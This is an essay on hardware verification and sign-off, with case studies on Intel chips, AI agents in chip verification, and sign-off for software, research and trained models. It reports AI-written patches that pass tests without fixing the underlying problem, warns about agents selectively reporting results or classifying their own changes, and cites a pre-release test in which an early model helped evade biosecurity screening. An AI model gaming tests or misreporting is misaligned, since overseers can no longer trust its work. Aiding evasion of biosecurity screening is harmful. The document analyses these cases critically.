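- The 2024 analysis blames a mathematical mistake. To save time, the processor looks up a truncated remainder, which can be too low by up to 1/8. Some of the boundaries in the table have to move down by 1/8 to allow for this. The top one has to stay where it is, and Intel moved it.

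The evidence favors the third account. The gaps follow the wrongly placed boundary, a pattern that a copying error would be unlikely to produce. In Colwell's version, the Pentium started with the lookup table from the older Intel 486, but the 486 divided one bit at a time and had no such table. The Pentium's circuit also had eight unused rows, so saving space cannot have been urgent.

The check that would have worked depends on the cause. If a script dropped the entries, comparing the finished circuit with the intended table would have exposed the gaps. If the intended table was already wrong, the circuit would have passed that comparison, and the team would have needed a check based on the definition of division, such as a proof that the quotient times the divisor is close enough to the original number.

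Intel's testers found the Pentium's division bug in May 1994, when the chip was already on sale, and Intel quietly corrected later versions. That October, Professor Nicely, a mathematician, noticed that three Pentium computers got 1/824633702441 wrong while older machines got it right. The older machines served as a golden model, long after tape-out. Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed the accuracy. In December IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers, and a week later Intel offered everyone a replacement, at a cost of $475 million.

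Intel had estimated that a typical user would run into the bug once in 27,000 years, while IBM estimated that it could happen every few days. The estimates differed because the two companies made different assumptions about which numbers people divide. The 2024 analysis mostly supports Intel's estimate and finds that only Nicely seems to have noticed the bug in real use. So the bug did very little damage to calculations, and Intel's costs came mainly from how it treated its customers.

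### Sapphire Rapids and its many revisions

Intel's Sapphire Rapids server processor failed in a more ordinary way, through a long series of bugs found in sample chips. Clark's *Chipping away at Sapphire Rapids* describes a design with four chips in one package, 15 processor cores on each, and extra circuits for encryption and AI. Intel had not built a processor this way before. It sent the completed design to the factory for sample chips in December 2019. The processor went on sale in January 2023, nearly two years later than Intel had once expected.

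In between, Intel and its customers ran software on the samples, found bugs, corrected the design and waited for new chips, which typically took more than a month each time. By spring 2022 the team thought it was ready to ship. In May somebody found another flaw, and Intel postponed the launch again. Sandra Rivera, who ran the data center business, said only that the flaw affected the processor's performance.

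Digital Trends' *Intel has 500 bugs to fix in its next supercomputer chips* repeats a report from the website Igor's Lab that Sapphire Rapids had 500 bugs and went through 12 steppings, or successive versions of the silicon. In its statement to TechRadar for *Intel Xeon Sapphire Rapids suffers umpteenth delay*, Intel mentioned extra validation time but did not give a number of bugs. If the team made 12 versions one after another and waited a little over a month for the factory each time, the waiting alone would account for about a year of the chip's delay.

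More verification before tape-out probably would have helped here. Rivera concluded that the team should have spent longer on simulation, where bugs cost less to find and Intel could still have dropped features to simplify the design. Rivera said Intel "used to have a lot of this kind of muscle that we let atrophy". But Rivera also thought Intel had packed too many new things into one product, and a bigger simulation budget is an expensive way to compensate for that.

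No one outside Intel can tell whether the flaw from May 2022 broke a written requirement unless Intel publishes the details. It may not have, since a processor can be correct and still too slow, as some of the Verkor agent's designs were.

Those rounds of testing did not catch every bug. A few months after the launch, Intel stopped shipping some Sapphire Rapids models with up to 32 cores because of a newly discovered one, according to AleksandarK in *Intel Pauses Some Sapphire Rapids Xeon Shipments Amid Hardware Bug*.

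### Raptor Lake and voltage damage

A chip can also be correct when it leaves the factory and fail later. Owners of Intel's 13th and 14th generation Core desktop processors, the Raptor Lake family, reported crashes on machines that had previously worked. Hannaford's *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update* traced the problem to a circuit in the clock tree, the network that carries the clock signal around a processor core. High voltage and temperature aged this circuit, and the aging changed the clock's duty cycle, the share of each cycle for which the signal is high.

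That could cause a crash in, for example, a chip with a 5-gigahertz clock, where each cycle lasts 200 picoseconds. When the chip is new, the clock is high for 100 picoseconds and low for 100. A path that must finish within the low half and needs 95 picoseconds passes with 5 to spare. If aging shifts the split to 110 high and 90 low, the same path fails, even though none of its own gates has changed.

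Raising the voltage makes gates switch faster, so a worn chip that crashes may still work at a higher voltage. Intel calls the problem "Vmin shift" because the minimum voltage at which the processor runs reliably rises gradually. But high voltage also causes the damage, and Intel says the effects of repeated episodes can accumulate.

Part of the excess voltage came from the processor's own microcode, the built-in low-level program that controls how it operates. After examining returned processors, Intel found that a microcode algorithm had been requesting incorrect voltages. Slashdot's *Intel Releases Critical Microcode Fix for 13th and 14th Gen CPU Voltage* lists the four conditions that Intel identified:

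- motherboards that exceeded Intel's power specifications
- a feature that let the processor keep running fast at high temperatures
- microcode that frequently asked for high voltages
- microcode that asked for high voltages even when the machine was idle or lightly loaded

Intel's sign-off records aren't public, but the design presumably passed timing analysis with some margin for aging. Such a margin is reliable only if the analysis assumed the right voltages and temperatures. In the terms of an acceptance contract, the clock circuit depended on an assumption about its supply voltage, and the microcode and some motherboards violated that assumption. Different teams are responsible for these parts, and the motherboards come from different companies.

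Intel might have found this problem by running finished processors for months on the motherboards that customers buy. More simulation of the processor's logic would not have found it, because the logic was fine. A written limit that the microcode team had to respect might also have caught it. Intel eventually added a similar limit in a microcode patch that stopped the processor from requesting more than 1.55 volts.

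That patch was preventive, for processors that had not yet shown symptoms. Intel told owners whose machines were already unstable to contact the manufacturer or Intel's customer support. Two more patches followed. Intel said it released the last one after a limited number of reports about machines that had run for days under light load, where most people would not look for overvoltage damage.

### Silent errors in data centers

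Sign-off approves a design, and the factory then makes millions of copies, some of which have defects. The factory tests every chip, but only briefly. In 2021, engineers at Meta and at Google separately described processors in their data centers that returned wrong answers without crashing or reporting an error. Google's engineers reported a few faulty cores per several thousand machines.

In Meta's example, one core calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 as zero, when the answer is about 156. The software used the result to calculate a file's size, so it treated the file as empty and skipped it, and data went missing with no error message. The same core got many other calculations right, and engineers had to narrow a large program down to a few instructions before they could reproduce the fault.

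More design verification would not have caught these defects, because the RTL, the netlist and the layout were all correct. Longer factory tests would catch some of these chips, but a defect may cause errors only at certain temperatures, with certain data, or after a year of use. Data center operators therefore keep testing processors in service and run important calculations twice on different machines. The risk is small enough to ignore on a desktop computer, but a job spread over 10,000 servers will probably include several bad cores.

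### Repairing a chip after release

Engineers catch most of the bugs that sign-off misses by testing chips in the laboratory, largely because real silicon runs so much faster than simulation. With a sample Core i7, they could run more cycles in a morning than Intel had simulated for the full chip before tape-out. They also run real operating systems and applications, which exercise combinations that nobody put on a coverage list.

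Bugs found after a chip goes on sale often stay in it. The maker publishes them as errata, which list the ways the chip departs from its specification. Intel's 1995 list for the Pentium had 21 errata, including the division bug, as well as 16 clarifications and two changes to the documentation, according to *Intel's $475 million error*. An erratum resembles a waiver, except that the customers have already bought the chip and were not asked to approve the departure.

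Sometimes a chipmaker lowers a chip's specification instead of fixing the flaw. Some early Intel 386 processors got 32-bit multiplications wrong at particular combinations of temperature, voltage and clock speed, because the layout left too little electrical margin. Intel stamped the bad ones "16 BIT S/W ONLY" and sold them for older software. This was reasonable, since the chips met the reduced specification.

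Software can work around other bugs. In 1997 people discovered that one sequence of instructions would freeze a Pentium until somebody restarted it, and operating system updates prevented the freeze. Microcode patches go further by changing how the processor carries out instructions. The original Pentium couldn't accept them, since its microcode was fixed in the silicon. The Pentium Pro of 1995 had a small memory for up to 60 replacement microinstructions, which the computer loaded each time it started. Intel had added this memory for its own debugging and testing, and after the division bug came to value it for repairs.

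A patch can change only what the designers made changeable, and it can't restore worn-out circuits. Other faults require a respin, and the new circuit has to be checked again. Intel handled this well with the Pentium's division table. It filled every unused entry with 2 instead of making the obvious correction, which was to add the five missing entries. This removed the troublesome boundary between used and unused entries, so its correct position no longer mattered, and the new circuit needed about a third fewer rows than the faulty one.

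## What verification costs when designs are cheap to generate

Respins are expensive, but so is the checking that prevents them. The model calls for the four processor runs by Hsu's agent cost only $9.80 in total. At that price a team can afford to generate many candidate designs, but it still has to pay to check each one it might use.

### Where the money and time go

Much of the money spent on verification goes on staff. Zheng and colleagues cite 2024 survey data in which chip projects averaged more than 14 verification engineers and about 12 designers at their peak, with the designers spending about half their time on verification. If the two groups peaked at the same time, verification took up the equivalent of about 20 of the 26 engineers.

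A 2018 Siemens study found that FPGA verification engineers spent more time on debugging than on anything else, and that the time varied too much between projects for managers to plan around. *Evidence-Guided Repository-Level RTL Repair* (Du, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains that debugging is slow because the source code shows every path a design could take, but not the path it took in the failing run. An engineer is left with several plausible causes and has to run another test for each. If the failure appears six hours into a simulation, testing five possible causes one after another takes 30 hours.

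Public figures for machine time are rare. *Functional Verification for Endcap Concentrator ASICs in the High-Granularity Calorimeter Upgrade* (Lupi, Bergamin and colleagues, 2024) gives some for two chips that process data from a particle detector at CERN. The final sign-off runs took 140 hours for one chip and 117 for the other, with 32 simulations running at once. At an assumed five cents per processor core per hour, the longer run cost about $220. This was only the last of many runs, and a commercial processor needs far more, but the computing was cheap for chips of this size. Labor was expensive, because the team had found 357 bugs in the first chip and 67 in the second, and somebody had to trace each one. The team attributes the lower number partly to shared parts that it had already debugged.

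Commercial simulators typically require a separate license for each simulation running at the same time, and vendors rarely publish their prices. People without a license may be unable to check a design at all. *HWE-Bench* (Cui, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 417 real hardware bugs, but only 172 of them can be used without a commercial license. Large teams also buy or rent emulators, special machines that run a design much faster than a simulator can.

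The last few percent of coverage take a lot of work because the remaining items are rare. *Optimizing Design Verification using Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of several unrelated events that must all happen in the same clock cycle. If each of three events happens once in 1,000 cycles, they coincide about once in a billion cycles. A simulator running 1,000 cycles per second would need about 12 days to produce that coincidence once, so an engineer usually has to work out how to force it. AI agents also make the easy gains first. In several of the designs that Goli and colleagues tested, the first round of gap-filling added the most coverage. Their system stops after two rounds without improvement.

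### Why faster writing helps so little

Wang uses a simple model to show what happens when only the writing gets faster. Suppose a change takes 100 units of time, with 20 spent on writing, 70 on checks, and 10 on coordination and human review. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. If an agent writes 20 times faster, writing takes 1 unit and the total falls to 81, making the whole job 100/81, or 1.235, times as fast. Even instant writing would only raise this to 1.25.

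The checks offer more room for savings, if some of the old evidence still applies after the change. With reuse, the total time is

T = G/s + H + O + ΛV

where G is the original writing time, s the speedup in writing, H the coordination and review, and V the time to run every check. Λ is the share of the checking that the team has to repeat, and O is the extra time spent tracking which evidence is still good. Wang works through four cases:

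| Case | Writing | Review | Checks | Tracking | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 10 | 70 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Faster writing only | 1 | 10 | 70 | 0 | 81 | 1.23 |
| Faster writing, a quarter of the checks repeated | 1 | 10 | 17.5 | 4 | 32.5 | 3.08 |
| Faster writing, every check repeated | 1 | 10 | 70 | 4 | 85 | 1.18 |

In the last case, a change affects the whole chip, which can happen with a new clock speed or a signal that runs everywhere. All the old evidence is then out of date, and the team gains nothing from the tracking.

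Reuse saves time when

O < (1 − Λ)V

With these numbers, and leaving out setup, tracking that takes 4 units is worthwhile even if the team has to repeat up to 94% of the checking. Suppose setup takes 500 units. A change that needs only a quarter of the checks saves 48.5 units compared with rerunning everything, so the system breaks even after 11 such changes. If half of the changes are global, breaking even takes 23 changes. A team that makes a few large changes to a small block may never break even.

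### When candidates arrive too fast

An agent that writes 20 times faster can also submit 20 times as many candidates. Wang gives a basic condition for keeping up with them:

λqC / m < 1

Here λ is the number of candidates generated per hour, q the share that the team sends to the slow checks, C the average number of hours those checks take per candidate, and m the number of machines or licenses available.

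Suppose agents generate 40 candidate designs a day, each needs three hours of simulation, and the team has four simulation licenses available around the clock. The candidates need 120 hours of simulation a day, but the licenses provide only 96. The backlog grows by eight candidates a day and reaches 240 after a month. To keep up, the team can send at most 80% of new candidates to simulation.

Even 80% is too many in practice, because candidates arrive irregularly and a queue running near capacity takes a long time to clear the backlog from a busy day. In the simplest textbook queue, with one machine, the average time a candidate spends waiting and being checked is the average checking time multiplied by 1/(1 − load). That is four times the checking time at 75% load and 20 times at 95%.

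Human review may limit the team to even fewer changes. A reviewer who has six hours a day and needs half an hour per change can handle 12 changes, or 30% of the 40. False alarms from AI reviewers use up some of those hours. Buying more simulation licenses wouldn't help this team, because changes that finished simulation sooner would still have to wait for the reviewer.

The team therefore has to limit submissions. It can require each candidate to compile and pass a short test before it joins the queue, and it can stop an agent from submitting new work while its earlier work is waiting. Wang warns that these quick filters must not replace the mandatory checks, and that a filter based on estimates may reject unusual designs that are better.

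### When to stop verifying

A team can always run another test, so it needs a stopping point, which is often set by a deadline. According to *ISAAC* (2025), pressure to reach the market limits processor verification to a few weeks or months of simulation. *Chat Debugging* (2026) also accepts that the checks before tape-out can't go on indefinitely.

It would be better to keep verifying for as long as the next round avoids a larger expected loss than it costs:

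bugs the round should find × chance that each would force a respin × cost of a respin > cost of the round

The numbers that follow are assumptions, because companies seldom disclose what a respin costs them. Suppose it costs $10 million. Much of that could be delay, since Wang cites an industry figure from 2021 of 14 to 20 weeks to fabricate an advanced chip. A week of verification costs $300,000, made up of $100,000 for engineers and machines and $200,000 for delaying the product. One bug in 20 would force a respin if it escaped, so finding a bug avoids an expected loss of $500,000. The number of bugs found halves every week:

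| Week | Bugs the team should find | Expected loss avoided | Cost of the week | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | $2,000,000 | $300,000 | Yes |
| 7 | 2 | $1,000,000 | $300,000 | Yes |
| 8 | 1 | $500,000 | $300,000 | Yes |
| 9 | 0.5 | $250,000 | $300,000 | No |

(The first rows are a little too high, because one respin can fix several bugs.)

On these numbers, the team should stop after week 8. If the pattern continued, later weeks would have found 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1 more bug. The team therefore tapes out expecting one remaining bug and about a 5% chance of a respin.

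Schedule pressure makes teams stop verifying sooner. Suppose the manager will be blamed for a late tape-out but not for a respin months later, and so treats each week of delay as if it cost $600,000 in total. The manager stops after week 7, which saves the company $300,000 but adds $500,000 to its expected respin costs.

Uncertain estimates make stopping early easy to justify. Nobody knows whether one bug in 20 would force a respin. If the true figure is one in 100, the team should stop after week 6, and if it is one in five, after week 10. A team in a hurry can choose the low figure, and nobody can prove it wrong before the chip comes back. Bug counts also vary by chance. In a week when the team should expect two bugs, it has about a 14% chance of finding none, and finding none looks like a good reason to stop.

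The discovery rate can also fall because the tests no longer cover anything new. Another month of random division tests would probably have found nothing wrong with the Pentium. So before stopping, a team should run at least one round using a different method, such as a formal proof or tests written by someone who hasn't worked on the block. If that round finds five bugs when the old trend predicted half a bug, the rate had fallen because the old tests were missing the bugs that remained.

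### AI can make checking cheaper too

Wang accepts that AI may speed up the model's 70 units of checking as well as its 20 units of writing, and vendors say it already does. Cadence reports productivity gains of up to tenfold on selected design and verification tasks, and Synopsys reports reaching validated RTL up to 50 times faster, though Wang cautions that neither figure measures a whole chip project. According to *Shift Verification Left*, a sponsored post in Semiconductor Engineering, a queue that once took days to verify can reach high coverage in under ten minutes.

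In *Inference-Time Scaling in Agentic Hardware Verification Workflows*, Kumar (2026) had an agent write complete testbenches for four bus designs, at a model cost of $1.06 each. Kumar says this work usually takes 40 to 100 engineering hours, or $4,000 to $10,000 at an assumed $100 an hour, but didn't time any engineers. The $1.06 doesn't include the work of preparing the agent's input file, which has to list the behaviors to cover.

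Functional coverage on the four designs ranged from 81% to 100%. For one bus bridge, the paper reports 100% in one set of results and 81.3% in another, using the same method. A single attempt cost $0.04 and produced a testbench that didn't compile. With only the compiler's raw messages to guide it, the agent spent $0.81 and reached 44% coverage on the bridge. Adding a program that sorted the errors and identified the violated protocol rule raised coverage to 69% for another $0.14.

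The tests also exposed a bug in two of the four designs. When checking whether an address was in range, these designs truncated the number of registers to too few bits. With eight registers and three bits, for example, 8 becomes 0, and no address is below 0, so the design rejects every access. Almost any working test would have caught this. The result shows that the generated testbenches ran and checked something real, but it is little evidence of how they would do on a subtle bug.

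*VSpector* (Jia, You and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI can find subtle bugs cheaply. The system splits the RISC-V documents into individual rules, finds the code in a processor that implements each rule, and uses a model to check whether the code complies. On two open-source processors, it checked 5,685 rules for $909 in model calls and found 73 bugs, 42 of them new. Developers have fixed 19 of the new bugs and confirmed another 11.

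In one of these bugs, the processor could lose an interrupt if software wrote to a certain register in the same clock cycle. Comparison with a reference simulator would have missed this bug, because the usual simulators leave out the counters that cause the interrupt. A tool that runs random programs on the processors and compares the results with a reference found none of the 42 new bugs after 24 hours on each processor. But it found four known bugs that VSpector hadn't reported, so a team would want both.

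People still had to examine the reports. The system produced 1,083 suspected violations, and a second pass by the model, costing $39, cut these to 217. Two people then examined each one and judged 148 to be real. If each person took half an hour per report, the inspection took 217 hours and, at $100 an hour, cost about 24 times as much as the model calls. Without the second pass, it would have cost about five times as much. On these assumptions, $39 of AI work saved more than $80,000 of human work. However, nobody checked how many real bugs the model discarded.

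Checked findings also cost more than unchecked ones in *Mjolnir* (2026), which describes agents that look for security flaws in firmware and RTL. A single agent without review cost $3.50 to $4.60 per run. The full system, which reviews its findings and writes programs to demonstrate them, cost more than ten times as much, though discovery was still the largest expense.

Size can also be a problem. The agent in *UCAgent* (2026) found three previously unknown bugs in an arithmetic module by itself, but it couldn't finish a module of 155,408 lines in the normal way. It finished in eight hours with a person's help, which is fast for a module that large.

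Agents have improved most visibly at repairing bugs. HWE-Bench gives an agent a bug report and a whole hardware project, and the agent has to find the cause and change the code, which is close to what many engineers do all day. In April, the best agent repaired 70.7% of the bugs. *OriGent* (Cui, Zhou and Zhuo, 2026) reports that by November, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 99.0% on a revised version of the benchmark. The revision may account for some of the gain, but hardly for most of it.

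The benchmark counts a repair as successful if a hidden test that failed on the old code passes on the new code. Someone had already found each bug and described its symptoms, so the benchmark doesn't measure the search for unknown bugs. *REFORGE* (2026) points out that passing a testbench doesn't prove that a repair has removed the defect or left other behavior unchanged. Agents have done worse on other repair tasks. In *SecRTL-Bench* (2026), models were much better at diagnosing security flaws than at repairing them. When *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (2026) required a formal proof of each repair, the system worked reliably on only one of six designs. The causes included ambiguous specifications and properties that could hold vacuously, and a better repair agent alone wouldn't remove these.

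Failed repairs also cost money. Cui, Zhou and Zhuo trained a smaller open model that solved 74.2% of the tasks. It generated an average of 143,000 tokens per task it solved and 298,000 per task it didn't. A team pays for the tokens either way, and has to run the checks to find out which repairs worked.

These results suggest that verification will probably become cheaper. Agents can already write a usable testbench for a small block, audit a processor against its specification and repair most reported bugs, for a tiny fraction of an engineer's salary. But the studies measured coverage, confirmed bugs and repaired bugs, not the full cost of getting a change accepted on a commercial chip. Zheng and colleagues list rigorous evaluation of cost and human effort among the field's main challenges.

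In Wang's model, if AI made the writing 20 times faster and all the checks 50 times faster, the total would fall from 100 units to 12.4, about an eightfold speedup. Human coordination and review would account for 10 of the remaining 12.4 units. The eightfold figure depends on every check becoming 50 times faster.

That is unlikely, because some of the time is spent running simulators and formal tools. NVIDIA, which makes processors for this work, says that simulation and formal verification still depend heavily on ordinary CPUs, and claims that its newest CPU runs selected workloads up to 1.5 times faster. Suppose half of the 70 units are machine time that speeds up 1.5-fold, and the rest is human work that speeds up 50-fold. The total is then about 35 units, and the whole job is 2.9 times as fast. Agents could exceed that speedup by choosing tests that need fewer runs, or fall short of it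 by running far more tests because each one is easy to write.

Under the stopping rule, speed may matter more than price. If AI cut the weekly cost of engineers and machines from $100,000 to $10,000, a week of checking would still cost $210,000, because the delay would still cost $200,000. The team would do just one more week of checking. But if AI also did a week's checking in a day, each round would cost about $50,000. The team could then do three more rounds in three days, and if each found as many bugs as the week it replaced, the chance of a respin would fall from 5% to about 0.6%. If the team used the extra speed only to tape out earlier, the chance of a respin would stay at 5%.

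### What would show that the bottleneck had gone

If checking were no longer the bottleneck, the number of accepted changes would rise as fast as the number of generated ones, and no more bugs would escape. Suppose a team used to generate 100 changes a month and accept 40, and two bugs a year got past its checks. It then brings in agents and generates 1,000 changes a month:

| Accepted per month | Escapes per year | Likely explanation |
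|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | Checking is still the bottleneck |
| 400 | 20 | The team is accepting work it hasn't properly checked |
| 400 | 2 | The bottleneck has gone |

In the second row, the customer gets ten times as many bugs, but a manager who looked only at the escape rate per change would see no problem, because that rate is the same as before.

The count has to include only separate changes. If an agent writes ten versions of the same fix, they count as one change, because the team needs to accept only one of them. The acceptance rules also have to stay the same, since a team could otherwise raise the number in the first column by granting more waivers. Wang suggests measuring the time from a request to its acceptance and including requests that the team never accepts, because an average over accepted requests alone would hide the backlog.

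No public data of this kind exists for a chip project that uses agents. In the 2026 industry survey by Verification Academy, first-silicon success fell and escapes in programmable chips rose, but few participants used AI throughout their verification. Escapes also take time to appear. A team that doubled its accepted changes this autumn may not know whether it checked them well enough until the chips have been in use for a year.

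## Applying sign-off to software, research and trained models

Chip teams put up with the cost of sign-off because it suits chips unusually well. Five questions help decide whether it suits another kind of artifact:

1. Does a written specification say what the artifact must do?
2. Is there a trusted reference to compare it with?
3. Can someone run a check whose verdict doesn't depend on the maker?
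4. Is there a clear moment of release, after which mistakes become much more expensive?
5. Would a failure cost enough to justify the checking?

For a RISC-V processor, all five answers are yes. The instruction set is public, Spike already exists, a timing analyzer gives the same result whoever wrote the RTL, tape-out happens on a particular day, and a respin can cost millions. Other kinds of work can still use sign-off if an answer is "no", but that answer shows which part of the process will be weak.

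### Machine-checked mathematics

In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, the author writes both the theorem and the proof as code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones. The result is the same whether the author is a professor, a student or an AI system.

In November 2026, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The theorem concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas for larger tables have many more terms, but still differ only in their signs. The determinant is quick to compute. Valiant conjectured that the permanent isn't, meaning that any circuit of additions and multiplications that computes it for an n-by-n table needs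 a number of operations that grows faster than every fixed power of n.

*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's proof consists of a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean in 324 files. OpenAI published its own proof less than four hours later, with about 440,000 lines. Reading Anthropic's code at ten seconds a line would take about 200 hours, but nobody has to read it to know that the steps are valid, because Lean checks them.

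Somebody has to read the formal theorem. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) points out that Lean can't check whether it is the theorem the paper describes, or whether a premise is missing or a definition has changed. Suppose a formal version defined a small circuit as one with at most n operations, instead of at most some fixed power of n. An n-by-n table has n² entries, so on a large table n operations can't use them all. The theorem would be trivially true, and Lean would accept the proof.

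The opposite mistake is to write a statement that is false and so cannot be proved. In some number systems 1 + 1 equals 0, so adding and subtracting are the same, and the permanent equals the determinant. Anthropic's theorem covers these systems too, so it needs a different polynomial for them. A statement that used the permanent everywhere would be false.

The statement and the definitions behind it are much shorter than the proof, so a specialist can read them closely. Lean can also list the axioms that a proof relies on, which would expose an extra assumption. A good test of the definitions is to prove a well-known result with them, such as that the determinant has small circuits. The faulty definition above would fail this test, because the determinant also depends on all n² entries.

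Having two proofs also helps. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that they share some ideas but differ at key points. Someone could try to prove in Lean that the two companies' statements are equivalent, much as an equivalence checker compares two circuits. Failure would suggest that the definitions differ, but success wouldn't rule out a mistake that both statements share.

Mathematics has no equivalent of tape-out, since an author can withdraw a paper, and a wrong theorem usually only wastes work. But running the kernel takes so little effort that it is worth doing even when the stakes are low. A correct statement can still mislead people who hear about it secondhand. The VP ≠ VNP result does not settle P versus NP, the more famous question about ordinary computers, but Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) lists the belief that it does as a common mix-up.

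### Software and its maintainers

Sign-off suits some software nearly as well as it suits a processor. The AI-written C compiler, for example, had a language standard to follow and could be compared with GCC. But much everyday programming starts from a short bug report, and the only reference is the old version, which has at least one bug.

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for AI agents, uses real problems from open-source projects and grades each fix by running tests. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, asked whether the maintainers who run those projects would accept the fixes. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes, according to The Decoder. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. Many of the rejections were for code that passed the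 tests without fixing the underlying problem, rather than for style.

An agent that passes the tests on 60% of tasks would therefore have produced an acceptable patch on about 30%. This figure probably understates what agents can do now. METR used agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 and did not let them revise their work after comments, which a human contributor would have been able to do.

Tests can also reject good patches. OpenAI explains that the tests in open-source projects are sometimes too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change. If a test checks for the exact message "File missing", a patch that prints "No such file" fails. A team that relies on such tests will get both false acceptances and false rejections, which a maintainer has to sort out.

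In March 2026, after several outages of its shopping site, Amazon began requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. One outage lasted six hours and kept customers from checking out or seeing prices. An internal briefing described a "trend of incidents" linked to "Gen-AI assisted changes", according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

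Amazon disputed that account of the causes. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, the company said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that its root cause was an engineer acting on inaccurate information, not faulty AI-written code. If so, a rule about reviewing AI-written code doesn't quite address the problem, though a senior engineer might still have recognized that the information was wrong. Neither account includes figures on whether outages became rarer afterwards. As AI tools write more of the code, a rule for AI-assisted changes comes to cover nearly all changes, and the senior engineers may not have time to read them all.

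### When a patch is cheap

A shop's website also differs from a chip in that its owner can change it in minutes. Suppose the shop takes a million orders an hour, and a new version loses one order in 1,000. If engineers release it to everyone, they lose about 1,000 orders in the first hour. If they send it 1% of the traffic, they lose about ten, notice the errors and restore the old version.

Losing those ten orders may cost less than another month of testing. Real customers also do things that no tester thought of. So for most changes to a website, a quick check, a gradual release and good monitoring will usually catch more bugs for less money than a single extensive sign-off before release.

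Restoring the old version works only if the damage is visible and reversible. It doesn't bring back deleted records or make leaked passwords secret again. If nobody is measuring the thing that broke, a bug that charges some customers two cents too much could go unnoticed for a year. And a company that releases hundreds of agent-written changes a day may have trouble finding the one to undo.

It seems sensible to match the gate to the change. A new button color can go out after automatic tests, while a program that rewrites every customer's payment record deserves something like a tape-out review, with a named approver, a rehearsal on a copy of the data and a written recovery plan. Whoever classifies the changes then has a lot of power, so an agent shouldn't classify its own.

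### Research proposals

A research proposal has no specification, because if anyone could say exactly what the research should find, there would be little reason to do it. Sign-off would have to rely on someone's judgment of whether the idea is good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can make that judgment, using AI safety research proposals.

They first had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals. Experienced researchers scored each one from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then looked at how often other researchers would prefer the same proposal:

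| Which preferences they counted | Estimated agreement between researchers |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| Strongly confident ones, after discussion | 68% |
| The final 92 pairs, with scores at least two points apart | 77% |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed little more often than coin tosses would. They would disagree almost a quarter of the time even on the final pairs, which Baig and colleagues chose because the researchers saw a clear difference. (A stricter method gives 83% agreement, but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.) A golden model that was wrong this often would be useless for checking a processor.

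The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' preference on 60% of the pairs, or about 55 of 92. Guessing would match 46 on average, and would match 55 or more about 4% of the time. Since Fable 5 was also the best of several models, the result is weak evidence that it has any skill at this task. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, scored near chance, although both do very well on general tests of AI agents.

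These results aren't conclusive. The sample is small, and Fable 5 scored 69% on a separate set of 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The objection seems fair, since a funder would normally look up related work before deciding.

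Writing good proposals is also hard for AI. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had AI agents write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature of several research communities up to 2025, then compared them with papers the same communities published in 2026. In a blind review, experts rated the AI proposals below the human papers. The gap was smallest for presentation and largest for expected success. A reviewer who takes clear writing as a sign of a good idea will therefore accept too many AI proposals.

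Using later papers as the reference could penalize an original idea that researchers had missed. But the AI proposals with no counterpart among the human papers got the worst ratings, which suggests that most of them were weak.

Sign-off suits research better once someone has decided how to measure success. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) argues that people can delegate tasks with a numeric, easily verifiable output even to AI systems they don't trust, while human researchers decide which numbers are worth improving. Before the delegated experiments begin, a team can write an acceptance contract that fixes the measure, the data and the number of attempts. This stops an agent from running 20 analyses and reporting only the one that worked. If the measure is poor, the research can satisfy the contract and still be worthless.

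A strict gate could also do harm at the proposal stage. A chip team worries mostly about accepting a flawed design, but a funder can tolerate many failed projects if one of them turns out to be important. Rejecting that project may be the funder's worst mistake, and nobody will ever know about it.

### Why a trained model has no specification or golden model

A company can write down how its AI model should behave, but only in general terms. One rule might be "help students with biology, but don't help anyone make a weapon". A question about how a toxin affects nerve cells could come from a student or from someone making a weapon. Someone has to judge each case, and the rule provides no method for doing so. There are also far too many cases to list, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

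A golden model would have to be another system that already gives the right response to each prompt. A company that had such a system could sell it instead of the new model. Comparing the new model with the company's previous one can show what has changed, but many of the changes are improvements, and most questions have many acceptable answers.

Trained models also lack the usual chain of comparisons. An engineer can compare a netlist with readable RTL, but a trained model consists of billions of numbers that a training program adjusted, with no readable design to compare them with. An exception is when a company compresses a model to save money. The original is then a proper reference, and engineers can measure how often the compressed copy differs from it.

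Companies can still test particular behaviors. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, examined OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates:

- October 26: SecureBio gets access.
- October 30: It delivers preliminary findings.
- November 6: OpenAI supplies updated versions.
- November 13: SecureBio delivers its final report.
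- November 17: OpenAI releases the model.

OpenAI protects the model in two layers. The model itself should refuse dangerous requests, and separate classifiers should catch what it doesn't refuse. SecureBio tested an early version with the classifiers turned off, and it rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused them all along.

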